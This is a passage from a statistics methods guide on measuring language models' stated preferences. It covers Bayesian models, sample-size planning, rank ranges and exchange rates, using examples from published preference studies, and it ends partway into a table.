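2. For each option, draw λ from Gamma(a + wins, b + the sum of Z over its pairs).

In the invented case with a = b = 1, suppose the current strengths are 4 and 1. Step 1 draws Z from Gamma(100, 5), which gives a value near 20. If Z is 20, step 2 draws λ(X) from Gamma(81, 21) and λ(Y) from Gamma(21, 21). The share λ(X)/(λ(X) + λ(Y)) follows Beta(81, 21) whatever the value of Z, so the sampler reproduces the exact answer.

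Gamma priors treat all strengths as independent, which makes it awkward to add effects that several choices share. *Pólya-Gamma* sampling avoids this problem by drawing a random weight for each comparison. Given these weights, the log-odds model becomes an ordinary regression with normal errors, and wording and pair effects can be added as extra terms. *Comparative Judgement Modeling to Map Forced Marriage at Local Levels* (2022) uses this method with correlated priors for the local areas it compares. A study of language models could do the same for similar options, such as "You receive $1,000" and "You receive $1,100".

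Gibbs samplers need a convenient formula for each step. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, the default in software such as Stan, needs only the slope of the log posterior, which it uses to make long moves through the space of possible values, so it also handles Thurstonian models with a separate sigma for each option. It can get stuck when the standard deviation of a group of effects is close to zero, because all the effects in the group must then be tiny too. The usual remedy is to write each effect as a standard normal draw multiplied by the group's standard deviation, as Prolific does.

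The *Laplace approximation* is much faster. It finds the peak of the posterior and fits a normal curve with the same curvature there. For 80 choices out of 100, with a flat prior on the share, it gives an interval of 0.87 to 1.83, against an exact 0.90 to 1.87. For ten out of ten, it gives 0.35 to 4.45, against an exact 0.92 to 6.07. The approximation therefore works when a pair has plenty of choices on both sides, but it fails for unanimous pairs, which are the reason a prior is attractive.

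### Checking the prior and the fit

The prior on the spread between wordings deserves the most scrutiny, because a study usually has few wordings. Even if the analyst knew each wording's effect exactly, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation would run from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate with ten wordings, and from 0.6 to 3.7 times with four. With only four, the prior largely determines how wide the final interval is. The analyst can check the prior's influence by refitting the model with a narrower and a wider prior on this spread, and reporting the results if they differ.

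A prior copied from another study can be badly wrong for the new one. Prolific gives the standard deviation of its demographic adjustments an exponential prior with a mean of 1/12. That may suit age groups, which differ modestly in their chatbot preferences. On the same scale (half the log-odds), the wordings of the invented case would need a standard deviation of about 1.1. The prior probability of a value that large is about three in a million. Data from ten wordings could not fully outweigh this prior, so the interval would be too narrow.

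A *posterior predictive check* tests the rest of the model. The analyst draws parameters from the posterior, simulates new studies and looks for features of the real data that the simulations rarely reproduce. In the invented case, two of the ten wordings produced three or fewer choices of X. Fewer than one in 1,000 studies simulated from the Beta(81, 21) posterior have two such wordings, which reveals the missing wording effects. Beta(0.8, 0.2) fits better, but it predicts an average of 5.4 wordings with ten choices of X and 1.1 with nine, whereas the data have four and three. This mismatch is tolerable because about 9% of simulated studies contain at least three wordings with nine.

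The check can reveal only misfit that shows up in the statistics the analyst chooses. The total share of X, for example, would match perfectly under both models. Useful statistics include the variance between wordings, the gap between the two orders and the number of cycles among triples of options.

### Bayesian methods in use

Jayasinghe and colleagues use the posterior to decide which pair to compare next, a practice called *active learning*. Their application is marking school essays, but they test the method in simulations with 5 to 25 items whose true order they know. One rule picks the pair whose winner is most uncertain. Three look-ahead rules calculate how the posterior would change after either result and pick the pair with the greatest expected benefit. The uncertainty rule recovered the ranking best at low and moderate noise. At the highest noise level, a look-ahead rule designed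 to separate the items did better.

Unlike a bootstrap with fixed pairs, the posterior needs no correction for this selection if the choice of each pair depends only on answers already recorded. This holds only if the model is right. With 15 items and 450 comparisons, the uncertainty rule selected just 49% of the possible pairs. Picking a random pair 20% of the time raised this to 72% without making the ranking worse. Jayasinghe and colleagues' proof that the posterior converges on the truth requires every pair to keep recurring. A more practical reason to include random pairs in a study of language models is that an analyst can't detect pair effects in pairs that the algorithm never compares.

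Their simulations include no pair effects and no equivalent of different wordings, and they judge success mostly by rank. When they replaced 30% of the outcomes with coin tosses at moderate noise, the typical ranking error stayed the same. But replacing 30% of choices this way would turn an 80% preference into 71%, which shrinks the utility difference from 1.39 to 0.90. They also propose a reliability score, which is 1 minus the average posterior variance divided by the variance of the estimated utilities. In the invented case, the standard error is 0.25 without wording effects and 0.59 with them. If the estimated utilities have a variance of 1, leaving out wording effects would therefore raise the score from a mediocre 0.65 to an excellent 0.94.

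Rost, Figlia and Wallraff (2025) make that omission in a study of language models, *Stated Preference for Interaction and Continued Engagement (SPICE)*. They showed four models 30 short transcripts in which the user was friendly, abusive or hard to read, and asked each model whether it would like to interact again with a user who behaved that way. Each transcript appeared in four framings, for 480 trials in all, at temperature 0. The study reports shares of "yes" rather than fitted utilities, and an appendix gives each share a flat prior and a Beta posterior. This method gives a reasonable interval even when all the answers agree. For example, Gemma 2 9B never said yes to an abusive user in 40 trials, and its credible interval runs from 0.1% to 8.6%.

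For the unclear transcripts, 93 of 154 valid answers were yes, and the appendix reports an interval of 53% to 68%. That interval treats the answers as independent, although they come from only ten transcripts. The main text corrects its significance test for clustering with a *design effect* of 8.6, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. Applying it here would widen the interval to about 38% to 83%. That is probably too wide, because the correlation used to calculate the 8.6 seems to include differences between the three tones, which alone would account for most of it. Still, the unclear transcripts clearly differ, since the paper's leave-one-out figures imply that one got 3 yeses in 14 answers and another got 15 in 16.

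The framing mattered even more. When the transcript appeared as one block of text, 28% of answers to unclear transcripts were yes if the prompt mentioned a scientific study and 88% if it didn't. Rost and colleagues report this contrast separately, which is more informative than any interval around the overall 60%. Their main analysis also includes a bootstrap of whole transcripts, which accounts for the clustering that the Bayesian analysis in their appendix ignores.

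The word "posterior" can also mislead. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted utilities to Gemma 3 27B's choices among 6,000 tasks, with a separate Thurstonian fit for each of seven personas. They illustrate what each persona likes by listing its top and bottom tasks, keeping only tasks whose "posterior σ" is below the persona's median, which they call the better-measured half.

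However, the paper describes fitting the utilities by maximum likelihood, mentions no prior and doesn't define this σ. It is probably the fitted choice noise. If so, the filter removes tasks about which the persona chooses erratically, even if they have many comparisons, and can keep tasks that have very few. Collecting four times as many completions would settle the question, because that should roughly halve an estimation error but leave choice noise about the same. The ambiguity matters little here because the filter only selects examples for a figure. Refits that left out one of the five sources of tasks at a time are a better indication of how stable the utilities are. The remaining utilities correlated with the original ones at 0.93 to 0.99.

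Fitting each persona separately was sensible. A hierarchical model would shrink every persona's utilities towards a shared set, on the assumption that the personas are similar. But the evil persona's utilities correlate negatively with those of the default assistant (r = −0.15). Shrinking them towards the others would make the evil persona look milder than it is, particularly on tasks with few comparisons.

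### Choosing between a bootstrap and a Bayesian model

A bootstrap of whole wordings is the better default when a study has several dozen wordings, a balanced design and a pooled target. It needs no assumption about how wording effects are distributed, it works with the researcher's existing fitting code, and readers can follow it.

A Bayesian model is worth the extra work when the data are sparse or uneven. It gives usable intervals for unanimous pairs, and it can separate the effects of wording, pair and order in one fit even if some combinations are missing. It can also handle adaptively chosen pairs without special adjustment, provided it includes the effects that matter. Anyone who wants to estimate the utility at a typical wording, or to find which options are most sensitive to wording, needs a model of this kind anyway.

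With only four or five wordings, neither the bootstrap nor the Bayesian model can estimate the spread between wordings well. But the Bayesian model has an explicit prior on that spread, so a reader who thinks wordings matter more can refit it with a wider one.

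## Deciding how many wordings, pairs and completions to collect

With P wordings and K completions of each, the squared standard error of an average share is (s_w² + s_d²/K)/P, where s_w² is the variance between wordings and s_d² is the decoding variance. A researcher who estimates both variances from a small pilot can use this formula to predict the precision of a larger study before running it.

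### From a pilot to a plan

Suppose the invented study is the pilot, with s_w² = 0.080 and s_d² = 0.089. The formula gives these standard errors for the population of wordings:

| Wordings | Completions of each | Total completions | Standard error of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.094 |
| 10 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.089 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.041 |
| 68 | 1 | 68 | 0.050 |
| 36 | 10 | 360 | 0.050 |

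Spreading 100 completions over 100 wordings instead of ten more than halves the standard error. To find the number of wordings for a chosen standard error (SE), we can rearrange the formula:

P = (s_w² + s_d²/K) / SE²

For a standard error of 0.05, the researcher needs 68 wordings with one completion each, or 36 with ten each. The second option uses 32 fewer wordings but requires 292 more completions. Even with unlimited completions per wording, the study would need 32 wordings.

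The standard error a study needs depends on the claim. For an 80% chance that the 95% interval excludes zero, the standard error must be at most the true difference divided by 2.8. If X's true lead over Y is 1.39 in utility, the standard error must be at most 0.50, or 0.079 in the share. This requires 15 wordings with ten completions each, or 27 with one each. With ten wordings and ten completions of each, about a third of repeated studies would fail to exclude zero.

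A small pilot can be badly wrong. If the researcher had tried only the eight wordings that favour X, the same calculation would have given three wordings with ten completions each. Without a pilot, 100 independently drawn wordings with one completion each are always enough for a standard error of 0.05 or less, because the variance of a single choice is never above 0.25. Near-duplicates from a language model asked for 100 paraphrases of one sentence don't count as independent.

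One faulty wording can have the opposite effect. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested several phrasings of the instructions for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Across four of them, effects of phrasing accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers ran on until they were cut off. Messing excluded that phrasing because it changed the answer format. Including it and scoring the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the figure to 70%. Reading some of the pilot's answers before trusting its variance components can catch this kind of fault.

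### How many completions per wording

Let c_w be the cost of writing and checking a wording, and c_d the cost of one completion. A study then costs P × (c_w + K × c_d). With a budget of B, the researcher can afford B/(c_w + K × c_d) wordings, and the variance is

(s_w² + s_d²/K) × (c_w + K × c_d) / B

After multiplying out, only two terms in the numerator depend on K. One is K × s_w² × c_d, which grows with K, and the other is s_d² × c_w/K, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

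K = √( (c_w/c_d) × (s_d²/s_w²) )

If a wording costs 20 times as much as a completion, the best K in the invented case is √(20 × 0.089/0.080) = 4.7, or about five. A standard error of 0.05 then requires 40 wordings, and the study costs as much as 1,000 completions. Reaching the same standard error costs as much as 1,080 completions with ten completions per wording, and 1,428 with one. The cost changes so slowly near the optimum that a rough guess at the cost ratio is enough.

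When extra wordings take no extra resources to obtain, it is best to collect one completion per wording. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this result for comparisons between language models, assuming the prompts are independent.

But collecting one completion per wording is a mistake in a pilot, because the researcher can't separate wording variation from decoding noise. The interval for the population of wordings is still valid, since the spread of the answers includes both, but the researcher can't use the allocation rule, compute an interval for the stated wordings, or tell whether a wording that produced Y usually does so. A single completion also can't balance the order of the options. With one completion in each order, a disagreement could be due to either order or chance. Two completions in each order balance the orders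 and help separate their effect from chance. This makes four per wording, which is close to the optimum above.

Indeed recommends starting with three to five runs per input for a similar reason, then using the *intraclass correlation* to decide whether more are worthwhile. This is the share of single-answer variance that lies between inputs, which are wordings in our case. It is 0.47 in the invented case, so even with unlimited completions per wording, the interval would be √0.47 = 69% as wide as with one. Indeed estimated the correlation for the accuracy gap between two prompting styles on maths questions, and the results varied widely between models. For Gemma 3 12B it was 0.89, and going from one run to five narrowed the interval by 3%. For Qwen 3 8B it was 0.02, and the same increase narrowed the interval by 54%. A value of K that suits one model can therefore be wasteful for another,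 even on the same questions.

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) uses a simpler rule from Miller (2024). The researcher runs 100 items ten times each, then chooses a number of completions per item, K, large enough that the average variance within items, divided by K, is far below the variance of the item averages. In the invented case, ten completions pass this test (0.009 against 0.089), but 100 wordings with one completion each would have been more than twice as precise. The rule can show when more completions are pointless, but it doesn't compare them with other ways to spend the money, such as adding wordings.

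Different wordings can also get different numbers of completions. If the target is the average over the ten stated wordings, the most efficient plan gives each wording completions in proportion to the standard deviation of its answers (*Neyman allocation*). *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, proposes a two-step version that estimates the standard deviations from a pilot. Here it would give 21% of the new completions to the fifth wording and none to the four unanimous ones, although some of those may be unanimous only by chance. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) recounts earlier work showing that noise in a small pilot can make the two-step method less efficient than an equal split. Adding one imaginary choice of each option to each wording's answers before calculating the standard deviations would reduce this problem.

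### Which errors each kind of repetition reduces

Messing's general formula divides each variance component by the number of things a study averages over. Applied to the fitted utility of one option, it shows what extra data can and can't fix:

| Source of error | More completions | More opponents | More wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding noise | Reduce it | Reduce it | Reduce it |
| An option doing unusually well against one opponent | No effect | Reduce it | No effect |
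| A wording that favours the option | No effect | No effect | Reduce it |
| A wording that affects only one pair | No effect | Reduce it | Reduce it |
| One fixed system prompt or persona | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Collecting more comparisons with only one wording can lower an interval's coverage. Messing used language models as judges of 4,676 contests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers. With one judge and one wording of its instructions, nominal 95% intervals had reasonable coverage at 100 contests but only 78% at 2,000. The extra contests narrowed the interval around the result for that judge and wording, which differed from the average over all three judges and five wordings.

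On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score and phrasing for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three phrasings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five phrasings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Beyond roughly 1,000 calls, more calls reduced the standard error only slightly.

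On MMLU, asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a pilot-based plan that used every available question before adding phrasings. The percentages from these benchmarks don't carry over to preference studies. In the invented case, wording accounts for 90% of the variance of the average.

### Comparisons among many options

The standard error for an option that appears in n choices is at least 2/√n, which gives a first estimate of how many choices to collect when there are many options. A standard error of 0.1 takes 400 choices per option by this formula, or 100,000 choices for 500 options, since each choice involves two options. The real number is higher because 2/√n is the best case.

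Pairs of options with similar utilities are best for putting neighbours in order. One completion from a pair the language model splits 50/50 carries as much information as about 25 from a pair it splits 99/1. But very close pairs are inefficient for measuring long distances. If two options are 6 units apart on the Bradley-Terry scale, comparing them directly with 1,000 completions gives a standard error of 0.64. Using the same total to compare neighbours along a chain gives 0.43 with five evenly spaced options in between (steps of 1 unit) and 0.29 with two (steps of 2 units). The ideal step is about 2.4 units, where the language model picks the better option 92% of the time. However, the chained estimates are reliable only if the Bradley-Terry model is right, whereas a direct comparison measures how the language model chooses between the two options.

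The shape of the comparison graph matters as well. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, derived error bounds for Bradley-Terry and Thurstonian utilities that depend on which pairs the study links. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that with many comparisons per link, the relative error is proportional to the square root of the graph's electrical resistance. For example, suppose a study has 100 evenly matched options and 9,900 comparisons:

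| Pairs compared | Comparisons per pair | Standard error of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 2 | 0.20 |
| Each option with 20 random others | About 10 | About 0.21 |
| Every option with the same reference option | 100 | 0.28 |
| Each option with its two neighbours in a ring | 99 | Up to 1.0 |

Comparing options with random opponents works nearly as well as comparing every pair. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) explains why: in a well-connected graph, the resistance between two options depends mainly on how many comparisons each is in. Comparing every option with a single reference option doubles the variance and makes every utility depend on any peculiarities of that option.

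The table assumes that Bradley-Terry is correct. If it isn't, new pairs are more useful than repeats of old ones. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) compares Bradley-Terry-type models with a weaker assumption, which requires only that choice probabilities follow a consistent order. Any connected graph of pairs gives the right answer under the stronger models with enough repeats, but many graphs leave an error under the weaker assumption that repeats can't remove. The language models that Chawla and colleagues tested violate even the weaker assumption.

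Once the options are written, sampling a new pair takes no more compute than repeating an old one. The researcher should therefore normally add new pairs, with one completion for each order of the two options, before adding repeats. Some pairs still need repeats, because tests for cycles and other kinds of misfit depend on accurate choice rates for individual pairs.

### Three designs in practice

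Mazeika and colleagues checked their choice of ten completions in each order at temperature 1 by refitting the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with other settings. GPT-4o's mean utilities changed more with the number of completions than with temperature. We should expect this, because sampling error with K completions is proportional to 1/√K, so it is about three times as large with one completion as with ten. Temperature mostly changes the scale of the utilities, which doesn't affect correlations. The result doesn't show that ten completions are enough, because that depends on the size of the differences a researcher wants to detect. With the roughly 179,000 answers they collected per model, they could instead have covered 72% of all pairs once in each order, though many of those pairs would have been lopsided and uninformative.

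*How AI Systems Think About Education* tested every pair. GPT-5.1 compared 144 teaching scenarios, in German, with five completions in each order, for 102,960 calls in total. In 7,606 of the 10,296 pairs (74%), all ten answers agreed, so most of the calls went to pairs that gave little information about the distances between utilities. Every call used the same wording of the question. Collecting one completion in each order under each of five wordings would have taken the same number of calls and could have shown how much the wording mattered.

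Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, had eight models choose between films from a list of 200 at temperature 0. Each run had 4,000 comparisons in three phases. The first aimed for at least 15 comparisons per film, the second paired films of similar strength, and the third concentrated on important boundaries in the ranking, such as those in the top quarter. Five runs gave 20,000 comparisons per model. When a model was given the same comparison ten times, 96 to 100% of its answers agreed on average, so exact repeats added almost no information. Since 200 films form only 19,900 pairs, the same number of comparisons could have covered almost every pair once.

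The rankings from different runs had average correlations of 0.83 to 0.93, depending on the model. Jee and Shaw also tried three similar wordings on four of the models, with 4,000 comparisons for each wording, and found average correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. They conclude that the rankings are stable across wordings. But two runs with the same wording agreed about as well as two with different wordings, so most of the disagreement between wordings could come from the choice of pairs and orders. Using the same pairs in the same orders for every wording would have separated the effect of wording from the effect of that choice. Rankings from a fourth question, about which film to recommend to a general audience, correlated with the others at only about 0.3, which is far too low for the choice of pairs to explain.

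### Stability curves

A *stability curve* shows how quickly a result settles as data accumulate. The researcher draws many random subsets of the full data at each of several sizes, recalculates the result for each subset, and plots how closely it matches the full result. For instance, *Don't Measure Once* (2026), which examines how often AI search engines mention a brand, draws 2,000 subsets at each size from one to nine of its ten runs.

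Such a curve always ends in perfect agreement, because the largest subset is the full dataset. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) notes this about its own curve, which tracks whether Llama 3.1 8B refuses harmful requests. One answer matches the majority of 20 answers for 92.5% of prompts, and three answers match it for 95%. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) avoids the guaranteed perfect agreement by sampling with replacement. In its studies of language models as substitutes for human judges, samples of 100 preserved 93.4% of the pairwise orderings in the full data, and samples of 300 preserved 96.7%.

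A flattening curve can still mislead if the subsets all share the same wordings. In the invented case, subsets with nine of the ten completions under every wording usually give a share within about one percentage point of 80%, but the standard error for the population of wordings is more than nine points.

The subsets should therefore consist of whole resampling units, and the halfway point of the curve is the most informative. For a simple average, subsets of half the units, drawn without replacement, vary around the full result about as much as the full result would vary between studies. In the invented case, subsets of five whole wordings have a standard deviation of 0.094, which equals the standard error from the variance formula.

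The choice of what to plot also matters, because the top rank can be unstable even when the overall ranking is stable. *FlavourBench* (2026), which ranks language models on culinary tasks, drew 5,000 subsets, each with about half of its 534 tasks. The median rank correlation with the full ranking was 0.952, but the top model in the full ranking came first in only 46.1% of the subsets. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found the same pattern when ranking prompts. Even with 200 examples, the most frequent winner typically came first in at most 60% of evaluations.

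Two independent fits can correlate at 0.99 and still not reliably order neighbouring options if the utilities are widely spread. Suppose 500 options have normally distributed utilities with a standard deviation of 2, and the two fits correlate at 0.99. Each utility then has a standard error of about 0.20, and each difference between two utilities has one of about 0.28. Neighbours near the middle of the list are only about 0.01 apart, so a fit puts them in the right order 51% of the time. Two options near the middle have to be about 55 places apart before their difference reaches 1.96 standard errors.

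The education study has the same problem at the top of its list. Its utilities run from −9.65 to 6.62, but the scenarios ranked second, third and fourth have utilities of 5.17, 5.15 and 5.15. With sigmas of 1, a gap of 0.02 means the model chooses the higher-utility scenario 50.6% of the time. The researcher would need about 30,000 completions of one such pair to expect a 95% interval that excludes a tie, even ignoring variation between wordings.

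*Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) used a stability curve to test how many comparisons a Bradley-Terry ranking needs, drawing from 10 to 1,000 per pair. It settled on a total of 12 × m × log(m) comparisons for m items. With natural logarithms, that is about 8,600 for 144 scenarios, a twelfth of what the education study collected. This may be enough for a broad ranking, but each scenario would appear in only about 119 choices, so the standard error of each utility would be at least 0.18 on the Bradley-Terry scale.

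### When to stop

A researcher can collect data in batches until the interval is narrow enough, instead of fixing the sample size in advance. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a set of guidelines for evaluating software engineering systems built on language models, recommends doing an initial set of runs and then adding more until the estimate reaches a preset precision or the budget runs out.

The rule for stopping collection should depend on the width of the interval, not on whether it excludes zero. A researcher who checks after every batch and stops as soon as the interval excludes zero has a much higher chance of a false positive than the nominal 5%. For confirmatory tests, Indeed recommends fixing the number of runs per input beforehand.

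The researcher has to calculate the interval's width from whole wordings, because a width calculated from single completions will eventually meet any target if the researcher keeps collecting completions of the same ten wordings.

A rule based on width can also stop collection too early. Suppose the researcher in the invented case adds one wording at a time, with ten completions of each, and stops when the estimated standard error falls below 0.05. The first three wordings produce 10, 9 and 10 choices of X, so the estimated standard error is 0.033. The researcher stops there and reports that the model picks X 97% of the time, without testing the fifth and eighth wordings.

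Requiring a minimum number of wordings makes this much less likely. If a fifth of all wordings favour Y, there is a 51% chance that none of the first three do, but only a 1% chance that none of the first 20 do.

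## Reporting ranks, differences and exchange rates with their uncertainty

Readers of a preference study usually want to know which options rank highest, or how much of one thing the model would trade for another. Both depend on differences between utilities, and intervals on single utilities are a poor guide to how certain those differences are.

### Overlapping intervals

Suppose a study fits Bradley-Terry utilities of 1.2 for a bicycle, 1.0 for a kayak, 0.3 for a tent and −2.5 for a parking fine, and every difference has a standard error of 0.3. If the four errors are independent and equally large, each utility has a standard error of 0.3/√2 = 0.21. The 95% intervals for the kayak (0.58 to 1.42) and the tent (−0.12 to 0.72) overlap, but the 95% interval for the difference between their utilities, 0.7 ± 0.59, excludes zero.

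A gap of 0.59 between the estimates is enough here to distinguish two utilities with independent errors, because such errors partly cancel. The two intervals still overlap unless the gap exceeds the sum of their half-widths, which is 0.83. That larger threshold would be right only if an error that raised one utility always lowered the other.

Whether two intervals overlap also depends on where the zero point is set. In the three-option example from Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, with the first option fixed at zero, the intervals for the second and third overlap unless their utilities differ by at least 2.9, although a difference of 0.75 is already significant.

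If the intervals for two options don't overlap, the interval for the difference between them always excludes zero. But a reader who scans a chart for gaps is comparing every pair, and may find a difference that isn't real. If the errors are independent and equally large, the chance of at least one such mistake is below 5% with up to five options, but not with six or more.

### From differences to rank ranges

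The kayak's rank depends on three differences, and a full ranking of four options depends on six. If all four utilities were equal, at least one of the six ordinary 95% intervals would exclude zero in 20% of studies. *Simultaneous intervals* are wide enough that all of them contain their true values in at least 95% of studies. The simplest way to calculate them, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. For six comparisons, this raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.64 and the half-width from 0.59 to 0.79.

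Four differences are larger than 0.79: the bicycle is 0.9 above the tent, and all three goods are at least 2.8 above the parking fine. The other two, bicycle over kayak (0.2) and kayak over tent (0.7), are unresolved. An option's best possible rank is one plus the number of options reliably above it, and its worst is the total number of options minus the number reliably below it. The bicycle has no options reliably above it and two reliably below, so it ranks 1 or 2. The kayak ranks between 1 and 3, the tent ranks 2 or 3, and the parking fine ranks 4.

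Simultaneous intervals on the four individual utilities would lose information if used instead. Each would extend 0.53 either side of the estimate, so the intervals for the bicycle and the tent would overlap, and all three goods would get a rank range of 1–3.

Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, use the same counting rule with a more precise multiplier. They use a bootstrap to estimate how the errors in the utilities vary together, then simulate many sets of errors from a normal distribution with that covariance. For each set, they divide the error in every difference by its standard error and record the largest result. The multiplier is the 95th percentile of these maxima. In the four-option example it would be 2.57, which gives a half-width of 0.77 and the same rank ranges.

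They also distinguish *marginal* ranges from *simultaneous* ones. A marginal range covers the rank of one option chosen in advance, so it needs only the differences that involve that option. Simultaneous ranges cover the ranks of all the options at once. The choice matters more in long lists. In the earlier example of 500 options, where each difference has a standard error of 0.28, Bonferroni corrections give an option in the middle a marginal range of about 150th to 350th and a simultaneous range of about 120th to 380th.

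Avelar Menendez and colleagues rank language models by human votes from Chatbot Arena and let each model's utility depend on features of the prompt. For maths prompts, Qwen-Max came first of ten models, but the marginal ranges of six models included first place. For prompts that demand specific answers, only Grok-4's range included first place. In a separate comparison of five models, GPT-4-1106 was clearly first for prompts shorter than 240 tokens. For prompts longer than 1,127 tokens, every model's range ran from first to fifth place.

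The counting rule carries over to a language model's own choices, with options in place of the ranked models. Features of the context, such as whether there is a system prompt, could replace the prompt features. The standard errors need more care, because Avelar Menendez and colleagues treat successive turns of a conversation as independent comparisons, while a preference study may reuse ten wordings for everything. If the standard error of 0.3 came from resampling ten wordings, the t distribution's multiplier for six comparisons would be 3.36. The half-width would grow to 1.01, and all three goods would have a rank range of 1–3. Their theory also assumes that the number of ranked items stays fixed while comparisons accumulate, which fits five chatbots with tens of thousands of votes better than 500 outcomes with about 36 opponents each.

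*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) avoids a separate correction for multiple comparisons by constructing one joint confidence region, an ellipsoid, for all the win rates. A win rate is how often an item beats a randomly chosen opponent. Two items are unresolved if the ellipsoid contains any point where their win rates are equal. Win rates don't require choices to fit a utility scale, which is useful when a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. But the ellipsoid is inefficient for long lists. To count as resolved, a difference must exceed 3.1 standard errors with four items and about 23.5 with 500, compared with 5.1 for 500 items under a Bonferroni correction.

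### Rank probabilities

A Bayesian analysis can report the probability of each rank. The analyst ranks the options in every posterior draw and counts how often each option comes first, second and so on. With flat priors and independent normal errors, the example gives:

| Option | Simultaneous range | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 1–2 | 75% | 25% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Kayak | 1–3 | 25% | 74% | 1% | 0% |
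| Tent | 2–3 | <0.1% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Parking fine | 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

These probabilities are more informative than the ranges because they show that the bicycle is the likelier winner. They also support a stronger conclusion about the tent, which is third with a probability of 99% although its range includes second place. The two orderings that put the tent third hold 98.9% of the posterior between them, so a joint 95% statement from the posterior would also put it third, and the difference isn't just due to the table treating each option separately. The simultaneous ranges are wider because they have to cover the true ranks in 95% of studies whatever the true utilities are, including when options are nearly tied. The posterior's 99% is correct on average over the prior, and a flat prior makes near-ties very unlikely.

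Ranks computed from bootstrap refits would give about the same percentages, because the refits scatter around the estimates in the same way. Avelar Menendez and colleagues describe earlier work showing that bootstrap intervals for ranks can contain the true rank less often than stated.

Bootstrap intervals for ranks can mislead when options are nearly tied. In an extreme case, 500 options have almost identical utilities, so the estimated ranking is nearly all noise. The bootstrap adds new noise around that ranking as if it were the true one. An option that was lucky in the original data therefore stays near the top in most refits, and an unlucky one stays near the bottom. The option that is truly best, by a tiny margin, will usually be somewhere in the middle of the estimates, and its 95% bootstrap interval for rank includes first place in only about 2% of studies. Simultaneous intervals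 would give every option a range of 1–500 in at least 95% of studies, which correctly reflects how little the data reveal about the order.

Posterior rank probabilities with flat priors have the same flaw. A model that estimates the spread of the utilities from the data handles this case better. Its estimate of the spread would be close to zero, so it would shrink the utilities toward each other and give each option about a 1 in 500 chance of being first.

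### Exchange rates

An *exchange rate* is the ratio between the amounts of two goods that a model values equally. Mazeika and colleagues estimate it in two stages. They include several amounts of each good among the options and fit a separate Thurstonian utility to each amount. They then fit a curve to each good's utilities:

utility of N units = a + b × ln N

Setting two utility curves equal gives the exchange rate. Suppose N kayaks have a utility of 1.0 + 0.5 ln N and N tents have 0.3 + 0.5 ln N. One kayak is then worth as much as exp(0.7/0.5) = 4.1 tents.

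Small errors in utility become large errors in this ratio. Let g be the gap between the curves (0.7) and b their shared slope (0.5), so that ln R = g/b for an exchange rate R. If the errors in g and b are independent, then approximately

Var(ln R) = (Var(g) + (ln R)² × Var(b)) / b²

With a standard error of 0.3 for the gap and 0.05 for the slope, ln R is 1.4 with a standard error of 0.62. The 95% interval for the exchange rate is 1.2 to 13.6 tents per kayak. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the gap, because dividing by a slope of 0.5 doubles its error and exponentiating then magnifies it further.

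An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the ratio itself would run from −0.8 to 9.0 tents per kayak. This includes negative values, which make no sense here, and it includes 1, even though the model reliably prefers the kayak. The symmetric interval on the log scale avoids both problems. It also doesn't depend on which way the ratio is written, since 1.2 to 13.6 tents per kayak is equivalent to 0.07 to 0.83 kayaks per tent. Percentiles of bootstrap refits have this property on either scale, but a chart of exchange rates should still use a log axis.

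If the slope's interval includes zero, the data can't rule out an enormous exchange rate, and a normal interval around ln R is misleading. If the two goods have different slopes, the exchange rate depends on the amounts compared. With a slope of 0.4 for kayaks instead of 0.5, one kayak is still worth 4.1 tents, but 100 kayaks are worth only 161 tents, or 1.6 each. A study should therefore state the amounts to which its exchange rate applies.

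A standard error from the second-stage curve measures only how much the utilities scatter around the curve. It misses the effect of a wording that makes tents more attractive in any quantity, because that wording moves the whole curve without adding scatter. For each bootstrap sample, the analyst should resample whole wordings and repeat both stages. Mazeika and colleagues exclude goods whose utilities fit the curve poorly, so each refit should apply the same rule, and the study should report how often this excludes a good.

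Putting the logarithmic curve directly into the choice model would require far fewer parameters. It would also prevent errors like the one an independent researcher found when rerunning the code, where the first stage ranked $600,000 above $800,000. Mazeika defended the separate stages because they allow researchers to test the logarithmic form, and said that comparing all pairs often puts the dollar amounts in the right order.

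### How one rewording changed the exchange rates

The same researcher also tested whether the best-known exchange rates from *Utility Engineering* depend on the question. In the original prompt, one option might be that 600 Christians are saved from terminal illness and the other that 500 Muslims are. Neither option mentions what happens to the other group. The reworded prompt adds this to each option, so that saving the 600 Christians means that the 500 Muslims die, and vice versa. GPT-4o's exchange rates moved much closer to one:

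| Exchange rate | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
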